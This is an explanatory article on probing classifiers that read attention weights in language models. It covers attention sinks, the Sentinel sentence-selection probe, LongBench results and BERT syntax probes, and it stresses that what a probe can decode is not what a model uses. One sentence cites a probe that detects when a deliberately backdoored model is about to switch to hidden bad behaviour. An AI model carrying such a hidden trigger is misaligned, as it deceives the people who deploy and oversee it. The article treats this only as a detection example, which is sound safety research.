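# Probing classifiers trained on attention features: what they can and cannot show about what a language model uses

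## How attention works and what a probe reads from it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts a label from signals inside a neural network. Researchers train the probe while keeping the network's parameters fixed. Most probes on language models take as input the vectors that store what the model has computed about each piece of text. Fewer use attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly the model draws on one piece of text when it processes another.

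Suppose a passage about a bridge has ten sentences, one of which gives 1932 as the opening year, and the question is when the bridge opened. In *Sentinel*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores each sentence in such a passage using only the attention it receives in one model, so that a second model can work from the few highest-scoring sentences. If the probe ranks the 1932 sentence first, did the first model get its answer from that sentence?

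The model may have used the sentence, but the labels that trained the probe mark only where the answer appears in the text, not what the model did with it. A model that had memorised the date during training might attend to the sentence and still give the same answer if the sentence were removed. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by training the probe only on questions that the model gets wrong without the passage. The passage as a whole therefore probably mattered, but this doesn't show which sentence did.

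### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, then updates these vectors in a series of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. Both add their result to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so a late hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention carries information about "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", and the feed-forward network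 there combines the two into a representation of the bridge in San Francisco.

Attention runs in parallel units called heads. The base version of BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The small model behind Sentinel has 24 layers of 14 heads, or 336. Each head multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices of its own to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information relevant to a token, the key represents the kind of information a token contains, and the value represents what the head passes on.

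To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every available token $j$. In BERT that means all tokens in the input. In models that write text from left to right it means $i$ itself and the tokens before it. The head divides each product by the square root of the query's length $d$, and the softmax function turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

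Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. For any one token and head, the weights sum to 1, so each weight depends on the scaled products of all the attended tokens. For example, three tokens with scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third product rises to 2, the first token's weight falls to about 0.42, although its own product hasn't changed.

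The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to this vector, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the content. Another matrix then maps the vector back to the size of the hidden state, and the model adds the result to the hidden state. A probe on attention weights receives only $\alpha_{ij}$ as input, so it has no access to $v_j$.

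### Attention sinks

The missing factor matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention but contribute almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines sinks by this mismatch, not by high attention weight alone. In left-to-right models, the usual sink is the first token. The same paper cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often takes the largest weight in 98% of heads. In a baseline model trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token took 46.7% of all attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

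A common explanation starts from the softmax. The weights have to sum to 1 even when no token in the text is relevant to what the head does, so the head needs somewhere to put them. A token with a very short value vector is a good place, because the length of the head's output can never exceed the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out:

$$\lVert o_i\rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

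A head might give 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output and the second contributes one of length 0.5, so ranking the tokens by attention weight would put the smaller contributor first.

Two experiments support this account. Qiu and colleagues added a gate to each head, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. This gives the head another way to contribute little, and the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% while the model's performance improved slightly. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which marks the end of a stretch of text. An even spread would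 have given it about 1/64. More than 90% of the attention from separators also went to separators, whereas it would be expected to spread widely if they collected information about the whole segment for other heads to pick up. The paper also computed how much a small change in each attention weight would alter BERT's predictions, and from layer 5 on the effect for the separator was very small. Because this calculation covers only small changes, it does not show what would happen if attention to separators were removed entirely.

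Some researchers dispute that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent arguments that the sink encodes structured, global information and shapes the output. Sinks may be empty in some models and informative in others, or may differ between heads in the same model.

Sinks also affect how researchers build attention features, the numbers they compute from attention weights and give to a probe. Zhang and colleagues take the weights from the last token of the prompt, since every token of the passage comes before it. For each head they add up the weights on a sentence's tokens and divide by the total on the passage:

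$$a_s = \frac{\sum_{t \in s}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{passage}}\alpha_t}$$

The division removes the effect of attention to the first token, but it also hides how much attention the passage receives in total. If a head puts 94% of its attention on tokens outside the passage and 3% on the 1932 sentence, the feature for that sentence is 0.5, because the whole passage receives only 6%. A head that puts half of all its attention on that sentence could produce the same value.

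### Training a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general framework. Researchers run inputs through a model that has already been trained on its own task and record some intermediate output, which Belinkov says can be attention weights. They then use a separate annotated dataset to train and test a probe, which predicts a property of interest from the recorded output. The score depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and that model's training data, so a report that "the model encodes syntax with 88% accuracy" wrongly attributes the score to the model alone.

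For attention features the usual choice is a linear probe, typically a logistic regression. With the 336 attention shares of a sentence in a vector $a$, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one learned number per head, positive or negative, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The label $y$ is 1 for an answer-bearing sentence, one that annotators or string matching mark as containing the answer, and 0 for any other sentence. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $-y\log\hat{y}-(1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})$, usually with a penalty on large entries of $w$. The language model is frozen, meaning that no error signal from this training reaches it.

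A probe with hundreds of adjustable numbers can fit accidents of its training data, so researchers hold some data back for the test. An 80/20 split is common. Settings such as the strength of the penalty also need separate data. Zhang and colleagues choose theirs by splitting the training data into five parts and validating on each part in turn. Sentences from the same passage should stay on the same side of the train-test split because they share a topic, a question and a pattern of attention. If one is in the training data and another is in the test data, the test score will overstate how well the probe works on new passages.

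Accuracy is a poor measure when only one sentence in ten is positive, because a probe that labels every sentence negative is 90% accurate. Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and chance is 0.5, which is also what the always-negative probe gets. If a passage has one answer-bearing sentence and 40 others, and the probe ranks the answer-bearing sentence above 38 of them, the AUROC for that passage is 0.95. That sentence still ranks third, so keeping only the top-ranked sentence would discard the answer.

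### Four kinds of probe with similar names

The literature uses "attention" for several different inputs, and results do not carry over from one to another.

A probe on attention weights, the kind discussed here, receives only the $\alpha$s, which show where each head drew from and how much. If we changed 1932 to 1941 in the bridge passage, the attention weights might hardly change. The probe then couldn't tell the two years apart, though it might still find the sentence that contains the year.

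A probe on the outputs of attention heads gets the vectors $o_i$. These combine the values from many tokens, so the year itself may be readable from them, but not which token contributed what.

Probes on hidden states are the most common kind. A hidden state combines contributions from attention, the feed-forward networks and the original token, so a successful probe is weak evidence about attention in particular.

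An "attention probe" is different from a probe trained on a language model's attention. In the version that the research group EleutherAI describes, the probe takes one hidden state per token and makes a single prediction for the whole text. Simpler probes average the hidden states or use the last one. An attention probe instead pools them using its own attention weights over the tokens, which it learns from the labels it is trained to predict. On a dataset of biographies, EleutherAI found such a probe attending to gender-related words. This shows which words help predict that dataset's labels, but not where the language model's own heads attend.

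### Four claims a probe might support

When a probe on attention weights does well, people draw conclusions of very different strength from it:

1. The label is decodable: some probe can predict it from the model's internal signals on data outside the training set.
2. The information comes from the model and not from the probe's own learning.
3. The probe tracks the property itself and not a correlate.
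4. The model uses what the probe finds.

A good score on properly held-out data shows only that a probe can decode the information from its input features. That is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe on hidden states that detects, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a deliberately corrupted model is about to switch to its hidden bad behaviour. Such a detector needs to flag the switch at the right time, whether or not the model's computation uses the direction the probe reads.

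It is harder to tell whether the information comes from the model, because the probe also learns. Belinkov reviews studies in which probes did surprisingly well on networks with random parameters, and others in which flexible probes memorised their data. A linear probe is less able to memorise than a deep one, but it can still do so to some extent.

Correlates of the label are a particular concern with attention features. When a head spreads its attention evenly over the passage, each sentence's share of attention equals its share of the passage's tokens, so the feature measures only relative sentence length. If answer-bearing sentences are longer than average, a probe can beat chance on this feature alone, even though the head's attention doesn't depend on where the answer is.

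The strongest claim is that a model uses the information a probe finds. No score on held-out data can establish this, because training and testing a probe does not change what the model does next. Barez and colleagues list this claim among the improper conclusions from probing. They also warn that a probe trained on attention patterns may miss what matters causally, since attention weights may not themselves drive the output (a point disputed since 2019). Inspecting the probe more closely does not establish use either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements and broke it down into simpler features of the hidden states. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour in relatively few cases. Choosing features by how active they were, as well as how well they matched, changed it nearly three times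 as often, in 17.6% of cases. This probe was trained on hidden states, but attention weights can also predict labels without driving the model's behaviour.

Each of the four claims does not strictly depend on the one before it. A model can use information that a linear probe fails to decode, for instance because the model stores it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, and weaker evidence that the model does not use it.

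### What a model can use

A model "uses" something if changing that thing alone changes the output in the way one would predict from its content. A claim about use also needs to specify the thing used, because one could change at least three things in the bridge example.

A model can use a passage of text, an attention weight, or information encoded in a hidden state. If changing the date in a sentence to 1941 changes the answer to 1941, the model used the sentence. If setting the attention weight from the last token to "1932" to zero makes the model lose the date, the model used that weight. If editing a hidden state to replace one encoded year with another changes the answer to match, the model used the encoded information. Editing the text usually changes the attention weights and hidden states too, so a text edit alone doesn't show which route the information took.

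The three can differ. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a two-step mechanism for looking things up in a text, and *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates it with a list of entries such as "scallops:50", each on its own line. An early "gather" head moves each entry's content into the token for the line break. A later "aggregate" head, working from the end of the prompt, attends mainly to the line breaks, finds the one whose content matches the question and moves that content to the answer.

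The model uses the text "scallops:50", since without it there would be nothing to find. It also uses what the line break's hidden state encodes. But the later head's weight on "50" itself can be close to zero, in which case cutting that attention should change little. The attention feature that a probe receives for the entry depends on how the text is split, even though the model's computation is the same either way. The feature is high if the line break counts as part of the entry and low if it doesn't.

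How often models work like this is an open question. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set the hidden states of chosen tokens to zero. In the small model GPT-2, accuracy stayed high in layers 7 to 11 when only the full stops and the question mark kept their states. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the question mark is the last token in the paper's example prompt, and the information has to reach the last token eventually. The full stops are stronger evidence, because at layer 7 they were enough on their own. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. When the researchers replaced the first full stop's state with one from a different text, DeepSeek answered according to that other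 text about 60% of the time at layer 4 and roughly 20% at most other layers. The same swap had almost no effect in Gemma. Low attention on a sentence's words could therefore mean that the content has moved to the punctuation in one model and something quite different in another.

Conversely, an attention weight can matter when the encoded information seems not to. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the nesting depth from the hidden states. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, whereas blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Blocking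 a random link lowered it by about one point. Depth was not entirely unused, however, because interventions on the queries and keys showed that the encoded depth and distance helped determine the attention weights that the model depends on.

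## Finding the sentences that contain the answer

Sentinel takes its attention weights from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues run the document and the question through this model, but it never writes an answer. A second model, the reader, writes the answer from the highest-scoring sentences alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as decoding which parts of the text the model actually uses, which is a stronger claim than the probe's training labels support.

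### From the prompt to 336 features

The prompt contains the document and the question and asks for an answer, so the next token would begin that answer. The model computes this token from the hidden state at the last position. Any information it uses for the token must therefore have reached that position, either directly or through other tokens. Sentinel therefore reads attention from the last token and needs only one pass through the model. It misses any information the model would retrieve later, while writing the rest of a longer answer.

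According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 14 heads in each layer of the 0.5B model share only two sets of keys and values. Seven heads therefore compare different queries with the same keys, so the features from the model's 336 heads are probably less independent than they would be if each head had its own keys.

Each feature is the share of one head's attention to the passage that falls on one sentence. (An earlier version of the paper describes an average per token instead of a sum, which matters if sentence length is a shortcut.) Suppose a passage has three sentences and the probe has only two heads to work with. Head A has a learned weight of 4, head B has a weight of −2, and the constant is −1:

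| Sentence | Head A's share | Head B's share | 4A − 2B − 1 | Probe's score | Plain average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.6 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The probe ranks sentence 2 first and sentence 3 last. A plain average of the two heads would put sentence 3 first, because head B gives it so much attention. The probe has learned to count attention from head B against a sentence, perhaps because head B tends to attend to the end of the passage whatever the question is.

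For any passage of three sentences, the three values of 4A − 2B − 1 add up to −1, because each head's shares sum to 1 and the total is therefore 4 − 2 − 3. Even if none of the sentences contained the answer, at least one value would have to be −1/3 or higher, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.42. The scores are therefore useful for ordering the sentences of a passage but unreliable for judging whether the passage contains the answer.

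This could matter in practice because Sentinel splits long documents into chunks, which are 1,024 tokens long by default. If it normalises attention within each chunk, the best sentence in an irrelevant chunk may outscore a good sentence in a relevant one. In an early set of results, the average score on the benchmark rose from 49.5 with chunks of 512 tokens to 51.9 with chunks of 4,096. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to longer chunks keeping more of the text together. Fewer comparisons between chunks would also explain the rise, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

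Normalising also hides how much of a head's attention reaches the passage, which can be very little. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues plot, the last token attends mostly to itself.

Adding each head's total attention to the passage as a feature would not fix this. The total is the same for every sentence in the passage, so a linear probe would shift all their scores by the same amount without changing their ranking. For the total to affect the ranking, the probe would have to multiply it by each sentence's share, which amounts to using the original weights.

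### Where the labels come from

Zhang and colleagues train the probe on 3,000 English questions from three existing datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA and HotpotQA). Each question supplies two sentences from the same passage, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't, for 6,000 examples in all. Sentences that contain the answer are much rarer in real documents, so the probe's scores are not calibrated for those documents, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

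In most cases a sentence is positive if it contains the annotated answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) provides better labels for its 113,000 questions, which require combining several documents. For each question, it marks the supporting facts, which are the sentences a person needs to reason to the answer.

One question in that dataset asks which South Australian city has the suburb that the cricketer Walter Giffen came from. One sentence in the passage says he was born in Norwood and died in Adelaide, and another says Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. A third says the football club Adelaide City won a title. A search for "Adelaide" would mark the football sentence as positive, and it would mark Giffen's sentence only because he died there. The supporting facts exclude the football sentence, but they are the sentences a person needs to answer the question, which may not be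 the ones a model uses.

To tie the labels more closely to the model, Zhang and colleagues keep only questions that the model gets wrong without the passage and right with it. This filter tests the passage only as a whole, so it does not ensure that positive sentences contribute essential information, as they argue it does. If a passage gives a bridge's opening year in two sentences, a question about that year can pass the filter even though neither sentence is essential.

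The filter also skews the sample towards questions the model answers correctly. The sample includes no cases where the model is given the evidence but still answers wrongly, and these will be common when the probe is used on long documents.

The last preparation step is to shuffle the sentences within each training passage. News articles tend to put the main facts first, so without shuffling the probe could learn to favour heads that attend to the beginning. However, shuffling may move a sentence such as "It opened in 1932" far from the sentence that names the bridge. The probe therefore trains on slightly garbled passages, although it is later used on intact ones.

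### What the reader's answers measure

The main test uses *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 21 datasets in English and Chinese that covers question answering, summarization, code completion and other tasks. The English documents average 6,711 words. For the multi-document questions, *LongBench* adds distracting passages to the ones that hold the evidence, up to a maximum length, and puts them all in random order.

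Sentinel has to cut each document to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. This means removing more than 90% of the text from the stories in one dataset, which average 18,409 words, and about 60% from the scientific papers in another, which average 3,619 words. Sentinel passes the selected sentences to the reader in their original order. LongBench scores most answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and summaries by a similar overlap measure.

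With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reader, the current version of the paper gives these averages over the tasks:

| Text given to the reader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sentences with the highest raw attention | 28.72 |
| Sentences chosen by the probe on the 0.5B model | 35.87 |
| Whole document | 36.27 |
| Sentences chosen by a probe on an 8B model | 37.27 |

The probe beats raw attention by about seven points, although both start from the attention weights of a small model. This is good evidence that the weighting of heads matters. The 0.5B probe scores 0.4 points lower than using the whole document, but in an earlier version of the paper it was ahead, by 38.02 to 37.30 on a different average. These differences are too small to support a claim in either direction.

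The earlier version also includes two baselines for interpreting these scores. One reader gets no text, and the other gets random sentences up to the same limit.

| Text given to the reader | English, one document | English, several documents | English, questions on meetings | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.72 | 22.26 | 16.46 | 15.62 |
| Random sentences | 28.22 | 30.68 | 20.33 | 30.20 |
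| Highest raw attention | 34.92 | 38.96 | 21.32 | 34.50 |
| Highest probe score | 37.73 | 46.16 | 23.03 | 40.41 |
| Whole document | 38.84 | 44.74 | 22.76 | 39.14 |

On single-document questions, giving the reader random sentences already closes more than half the gap between its score with no text and its score with the whole document. Part of the score therefore comes from the generous limit rather than the choice of sentences. The probe's advantage over raw attention is largest on multi-document questions, where distracting passages make up much of the text. HotpotQA, one of the three English multi-document tasks, also supplied training questions, so the multi-document results are not entirely a test on new kinds of data.

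The choice of sentences matters more when less of the document is kept. In one set of results, Zhang and colleagues kept a fixed fraction of each document. When they kept a tenth, the probe scored 34.3 on English single-document questions and raw attention scored 24.8. When they kept half, the scores were closer, at 38.2 and 35.4.

On multi-document questions in the same experiment, the probe's score rose from 38.1 to 42.7 when it kept a fifth of the text instead of a tenth, then fell to 41.0 when it kept half. Keeping more of the ranking never removes sentences that contain the answer, so the score presumably fell because the extra text distracted the reader. Answer quality therefore depends on both whether the probe found the right sentences and how well the reader handles the rest of the text.

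A method can also do well on this benchmark by judging relevance from the text, without any information about which sentences a model attends to or uses while answering. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reader, the 0.5B probe averaged 47.9 on the English tasks, compared with 44.0 for the whole document. A competing method called CPC reached 49.5. CPC uses a 7B model, trained for the purpose, to rank sentences by how similar their meaning is to the question. It is larger and more heavily trained than the probe, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

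The reader is also a different model from the one being probed. Even if the probe identified exactly the sentences that the 0.5B model relied on, the reader's success with them would show only that they are useful to the reader. Zhang and colleagues compared the selections made with 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models and found overlaps of 0.63 to 0.70 at a limit of 1,000 tokens and 0.74 to 0.78 at 3,000. Part of that increase is automatic, because larger selections from the same document overlap more. Still, the overlap is substantial, as one would expect if the probe picks up relevance to the question rather than a quirk of one small model.

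### How well the probe ranks sentences

The current version of the paper evaluates the probe only by the reader's answers and reports no sentence-level accuracy. The earlier version does give AUROCs for answer-bearing sentences against others, on the three datasets that supplied the training questions. They come from a comparison of three sets of features:

| Features | HotpotQA | SQuAD | NewsQA | Overall AUROC | Reader's average score |
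|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 336 heads | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 38.02 |
| At most 14 selected heads | 0.917 | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 36.56 |
| The 14 heads of the last layer | 0.861 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.912 | 37.24 |

For the middle row, Zhang and colleagues first picked the head whose attention was most informative about the label. They then added heads one at a time, preferring those that were informative but not strongly correlated with the heads already chosen. Using just 14 heads, about 4% of the total, ranks sentences almost as well as using all 336, so locating the answer doesn't require combining weak signals from hundreds of heads.

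SQuAD looks nearly solved, with a score of 0.999. It is probably the easiest of the three datasets, because its passages are short and its questions often repeat words from the sentence that answers them. HotpotQA is harder, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the evidence for its questions is spread over several sentences.

The last two columns of the table show that the selected heads rank sentences much better than the last layer does, yet the reader does worse with the sentences they select. One reason may be that the AUROCs come from the datasets that supplied the training questions while the reader's scores come from LongBench, so the selected heads may suit those datasets too closely. Another is that the limit of 2,000 tokens leaves room for many ranking errors. In a document of 400 sentences, an AUROC of 0.923 means that about 31 other sentences will outrank the answer-bearing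 one on average. But 2,000 tokens have room for perhaps 65 sentences, so the answer usually reaches the reader. A somewhat better or worse ranking would often leave the reader with the same evidence.

This also affects what we can conclude from the experiments with less training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 questions, and the reader's average scores were 38.03, 38.24, 37.92 and 38.02. They infer that the signal is already in the model and the probe merely reads it out. This is reasonable, since 500 questions give only 1,000 labelled sentences for 337 parameters, and a probe learning the task from scratch would do poorly with so few. But the reader's score would also stay flat if the probe's ranking got somewhat worse, so AUROCs at each size would have been a better test.

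The Chinese results are more informative, because the probe was trained only on English questions. It still averaged 40.41 on the Chinese tasks, against 34.50 for raw attention and 39.14 for the whole document. Almost all of the gain over raw attention comes from questions on a single document, where the probe scored 62.24 and raw attention 51.72. On the multi-document task, the reader scored 13.54 with no text, but its scores with sentences chosen at random (17.22), by raw attention (17.29) and by the probe (18.57) are too close to show much about the choice of sentences.

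The transfer makes sense because the probe's features contain only shares of attention and no words, so it could not have learned English vocabulary. Any understanding of the Chinese question has to happen in the language model. The probe contributes 336 fixed weights, and since the same weights work in both languages, the heads that attend to answer-bearing sentences in English must do much the same in Chinese. This would be hard to explain if the probe had only memorised its training data.

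### Attention scores without a trained probe

If the information comes from the model, we should be able to find at least some of it without training anything. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) does this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It scores each sentence by averaging attention over all heads in a layer, then over the sentence's tokens, and then over the second half of the layers.

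The scores separate evidence from other sentences with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.93 on three of four datasets. They work much better in later layers. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the AUROC is 0.59 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.75 in the second, 0.92 in the third and 0.91 in the last. Liu and colleagues chose the second half of the layers partly because of such results, but a single choice between two halves carries very little risk of overfitting.

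On the fourth dataset, TriviaQA, the AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.73. A sentence there counted as evidence if it contained a correct answer, and many passages have several such sentences. Liu and colleagues think the model usually focuses on one of them, which makes the others look like errors. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the labels include sentences the model did not focus on, and a probe trained on these labels would learn to flag those sentences too.

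Raw attention does well here but poorly as a baseline for Sentinel, which is a little puzzling. The models here are at least 14 times larger, the passages are shorter, and leaving out the early layers helps. Also, one study measures AUROC and the other measures a reader's answers. The results are compatible, but they suggest that a trained probe adds most when the model is small.

A middle option between a plain average and a trained probe is to choose a few good heads and add up their attention. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) selects heads by how much of their attention goes from the question to the relevant text. Ranking passages with these heads worked better than using all heads. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) builds on the same heads and computes a relevance score for each candidate passage from their attention, without having the model write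 out a ranking. It starts from the share of a head's total attention that goes to each candidate, averaged over a set of tokens such as those of the question. Unlike Sentinel's features, this share is small when the head mostly attends elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with 14 retrieval heads, which earlier work had identified by their role in copying from the context. Adding up these heads' attention gave a reader's average of 36.28, compared with 33.12 for all heads and 38.02 for the probe. Picking suitable heads therefore gives about two thirds of the probe's advantage over raw attention, and only the rest needs learned weights.

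The most important finding in *SelfElicit* is that, in the later layers, the models attended far more to the evidence than to other sentences even when they answered incorrectly. In the Giffen example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Norwood". Marking the high-scoring sentences in the prompt as important, including the one that calls Norwood a suburb of Adelaide, changed the answer to "Adelaide". Across all the HotpotQA questions, such marking raised the model's accuracy from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the entire passage, which controls for the effect of the markers and the added instruction, raised it only to 60.7%.

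In many cases, then, the models' attention had singled out the right sentences even though their answers did not yet reflect them. Anyone who took high attention or a high probe score as proof that the model used those sentences would have been wrong in these cases. The same gap appears when irrelevant articles make the passages about 15 times longer. The method selects less than 10% of the text in most cases and mostly avoids the irrelevant articles, but the models' answers get noticeably worse.

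### Changing the question

A probe could score well on all of these tests by finding sentences that look like answers regardless of the question. Sentences with names, dates and figures, for example, are more likely to contain the answer to almost any factual question. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues changed the question in the prompt that produces the attention features and measured how well the reader did with the sentences the probe then selected. The reader's F1 was 29.62 with the right question, 6.92 with another question about the same document, and 3.16 with a generic instruction in place of a question.

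The middle condition is more informative than the generic instruction. The generic instruction is unlike any prompt in the training data, so the probe may fail on it simply because the attention patterns are unfamiliar. Another question about the same document is an ordinary prompt, and it leaves every sentence's length, position and number of dates unchanged. If the probe ranked sentences by such properties alone, its selection would hardly change and the F1 would stay near 29.62, but the F1 fell by more than three quarters.

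Fixed properties may still contribute to the scores, but they cannot explain most of the result. The small model's attention weights contain information about where the answer to the specific question is, and a linear probe can decode it.

The test doesn't rule out cues that change with the question, the simplest of which is shared wording. If someone asks when the bridge opened, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The council argued for years about when the bridge should be opened" both share words with the question, but only the first answers it. A probe that relied on heads that match repeated words would select both sentences, and it would select different ones for a different question, just as Sentinel does. Distinguishing word matching from finding the answer would require documents in which the sentence closest to the question's wording doesn't contain the answer.

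## Reading syntax and unsupported statements from attention

In an early use of probes on attention weights, Clark and colleagues (2019) measured how much English grammar they could read from BERT's attention. The label for each word was its parent in a dependency tree. In "The council opened the old bridge", "bridge" is the direct object of "opened", so its parent is "opened", and the parent of "old" is "bridge". Linguists call the parent a word's head, but "head" here always means an attention head.

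Grammar is a good test because a simple rule based on word position already finds the grammatical parents of many words. For example, a determiner such as "the" usually comes right before its noun, so a probe is interesting only if it does better than that rule.

### Single heads without training

The first experiment requires no training, because it treats the other word to which a head gives the most weight as that head's prediction for each word. BERT splits about 8% of words into several tokens, so Clark and colleagues sum a head's attention weights to a split word's tokens and average the weights from them. They test every head in both directions, from word to parent and from parent to word. They compare the heads with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that works best for each relation.

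| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner of a noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Particle of a verb ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("stone bridge") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The best head for direct objects is right more than twice as often as the rule. The near-perfect score on particles is less impressive, since the rule gets 91.4%, and for nouns that modify nouns the best head does no better than the rule. No head does well on grammar in general. The best one finds 34.5% of all parents, while always guessing the next word finds 26.3%.

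Choosing the best of 144 heads after seeing the labels is a light form of training. It could produce a margin of a fraction of a point by luck, but not 47 points.

In the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token. This fits the account of sinks as tokens that receive spare attention weight when a head's specialised function does not apply.

The labels are partly a matter of convention. In "the city's bridge", annotators link "city" to "bridge", but the head that is best at possessives links "'s" to "bridge". Clark and colleagues count the head's link as correct. BERT learned by predicting missing words, not from annotated trees, so we have no reason to expect its heads to follow the annotators exactly.

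### Combining heads, with and without words

Since different heads specialise in different relations, Clark and colleagues then trained a probe to combine them. For a word $j$, it gives each candidate parent $i$ the probability

$$p(i\mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned numbers, 288 in all. This probe finds 61% of parents, far more than any single head does.

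However, it has to trust each head equally for every pair of words. The direct-object head gets the same $w_k$ and $u_k$ whether the pair is "opened" and "bridge" or "the" and "bridge". A second probe therefore computes the two numbers from the words themselves:

$$p(i\mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ are GloVe word vectors, which were made independently of BERT, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. The probe learns the rows $W_k$ and $U_k$. It can now rely on the determiner head for "the" and "bridge" and on the direct-object head for "opened" and "bridge". It finds the correct parent for 77% of words.

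How much of the 77% belongs to the word vectors? Clark and colleagues also trained a small network on the word vectors and the distance between the words, without any attention:

| Input | Parents found (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the next word) | 26 |
| Word vectors and distance | 58 |
| Attention | 61 |
| Attention and word vectors | 77 |

How much attention and the word vectors each contribute to the probe's score depends on which is counted first. The full probe scores 51 points above the simple guess. If attention is counted first, it accounts for 35 of these points and the word vectors add 16. If word vectors and distance are counted first, they account for 32 and attention adds 19. The word vectors' share is therefore roughly between a third and two thirds, because attention also provides much of what they contribute. The comparison is a little uneven, since the network without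 attention receives distances explicitly and has a hidden layer, while the probe has neither.

The second formula also limits what the word vectors can do alone. If every head gave the same weight to every pair, the sum would reduce to a term in $v_i$ plus a term in $v_j$. The second term is the same for all candidates, so it cancels. The probe could then give higher scores to words that are often parents, but it couldn't match a particular verb with its object. When Clark and colleagues ran this probe on a BERT with random parameters in its layers, it found only 30% of parents. Most of the last 16 points therefore seem to come from choosing the right heads for each pair of words. Still, 61% is the better figure for what a linear probe can decode from attention alone.

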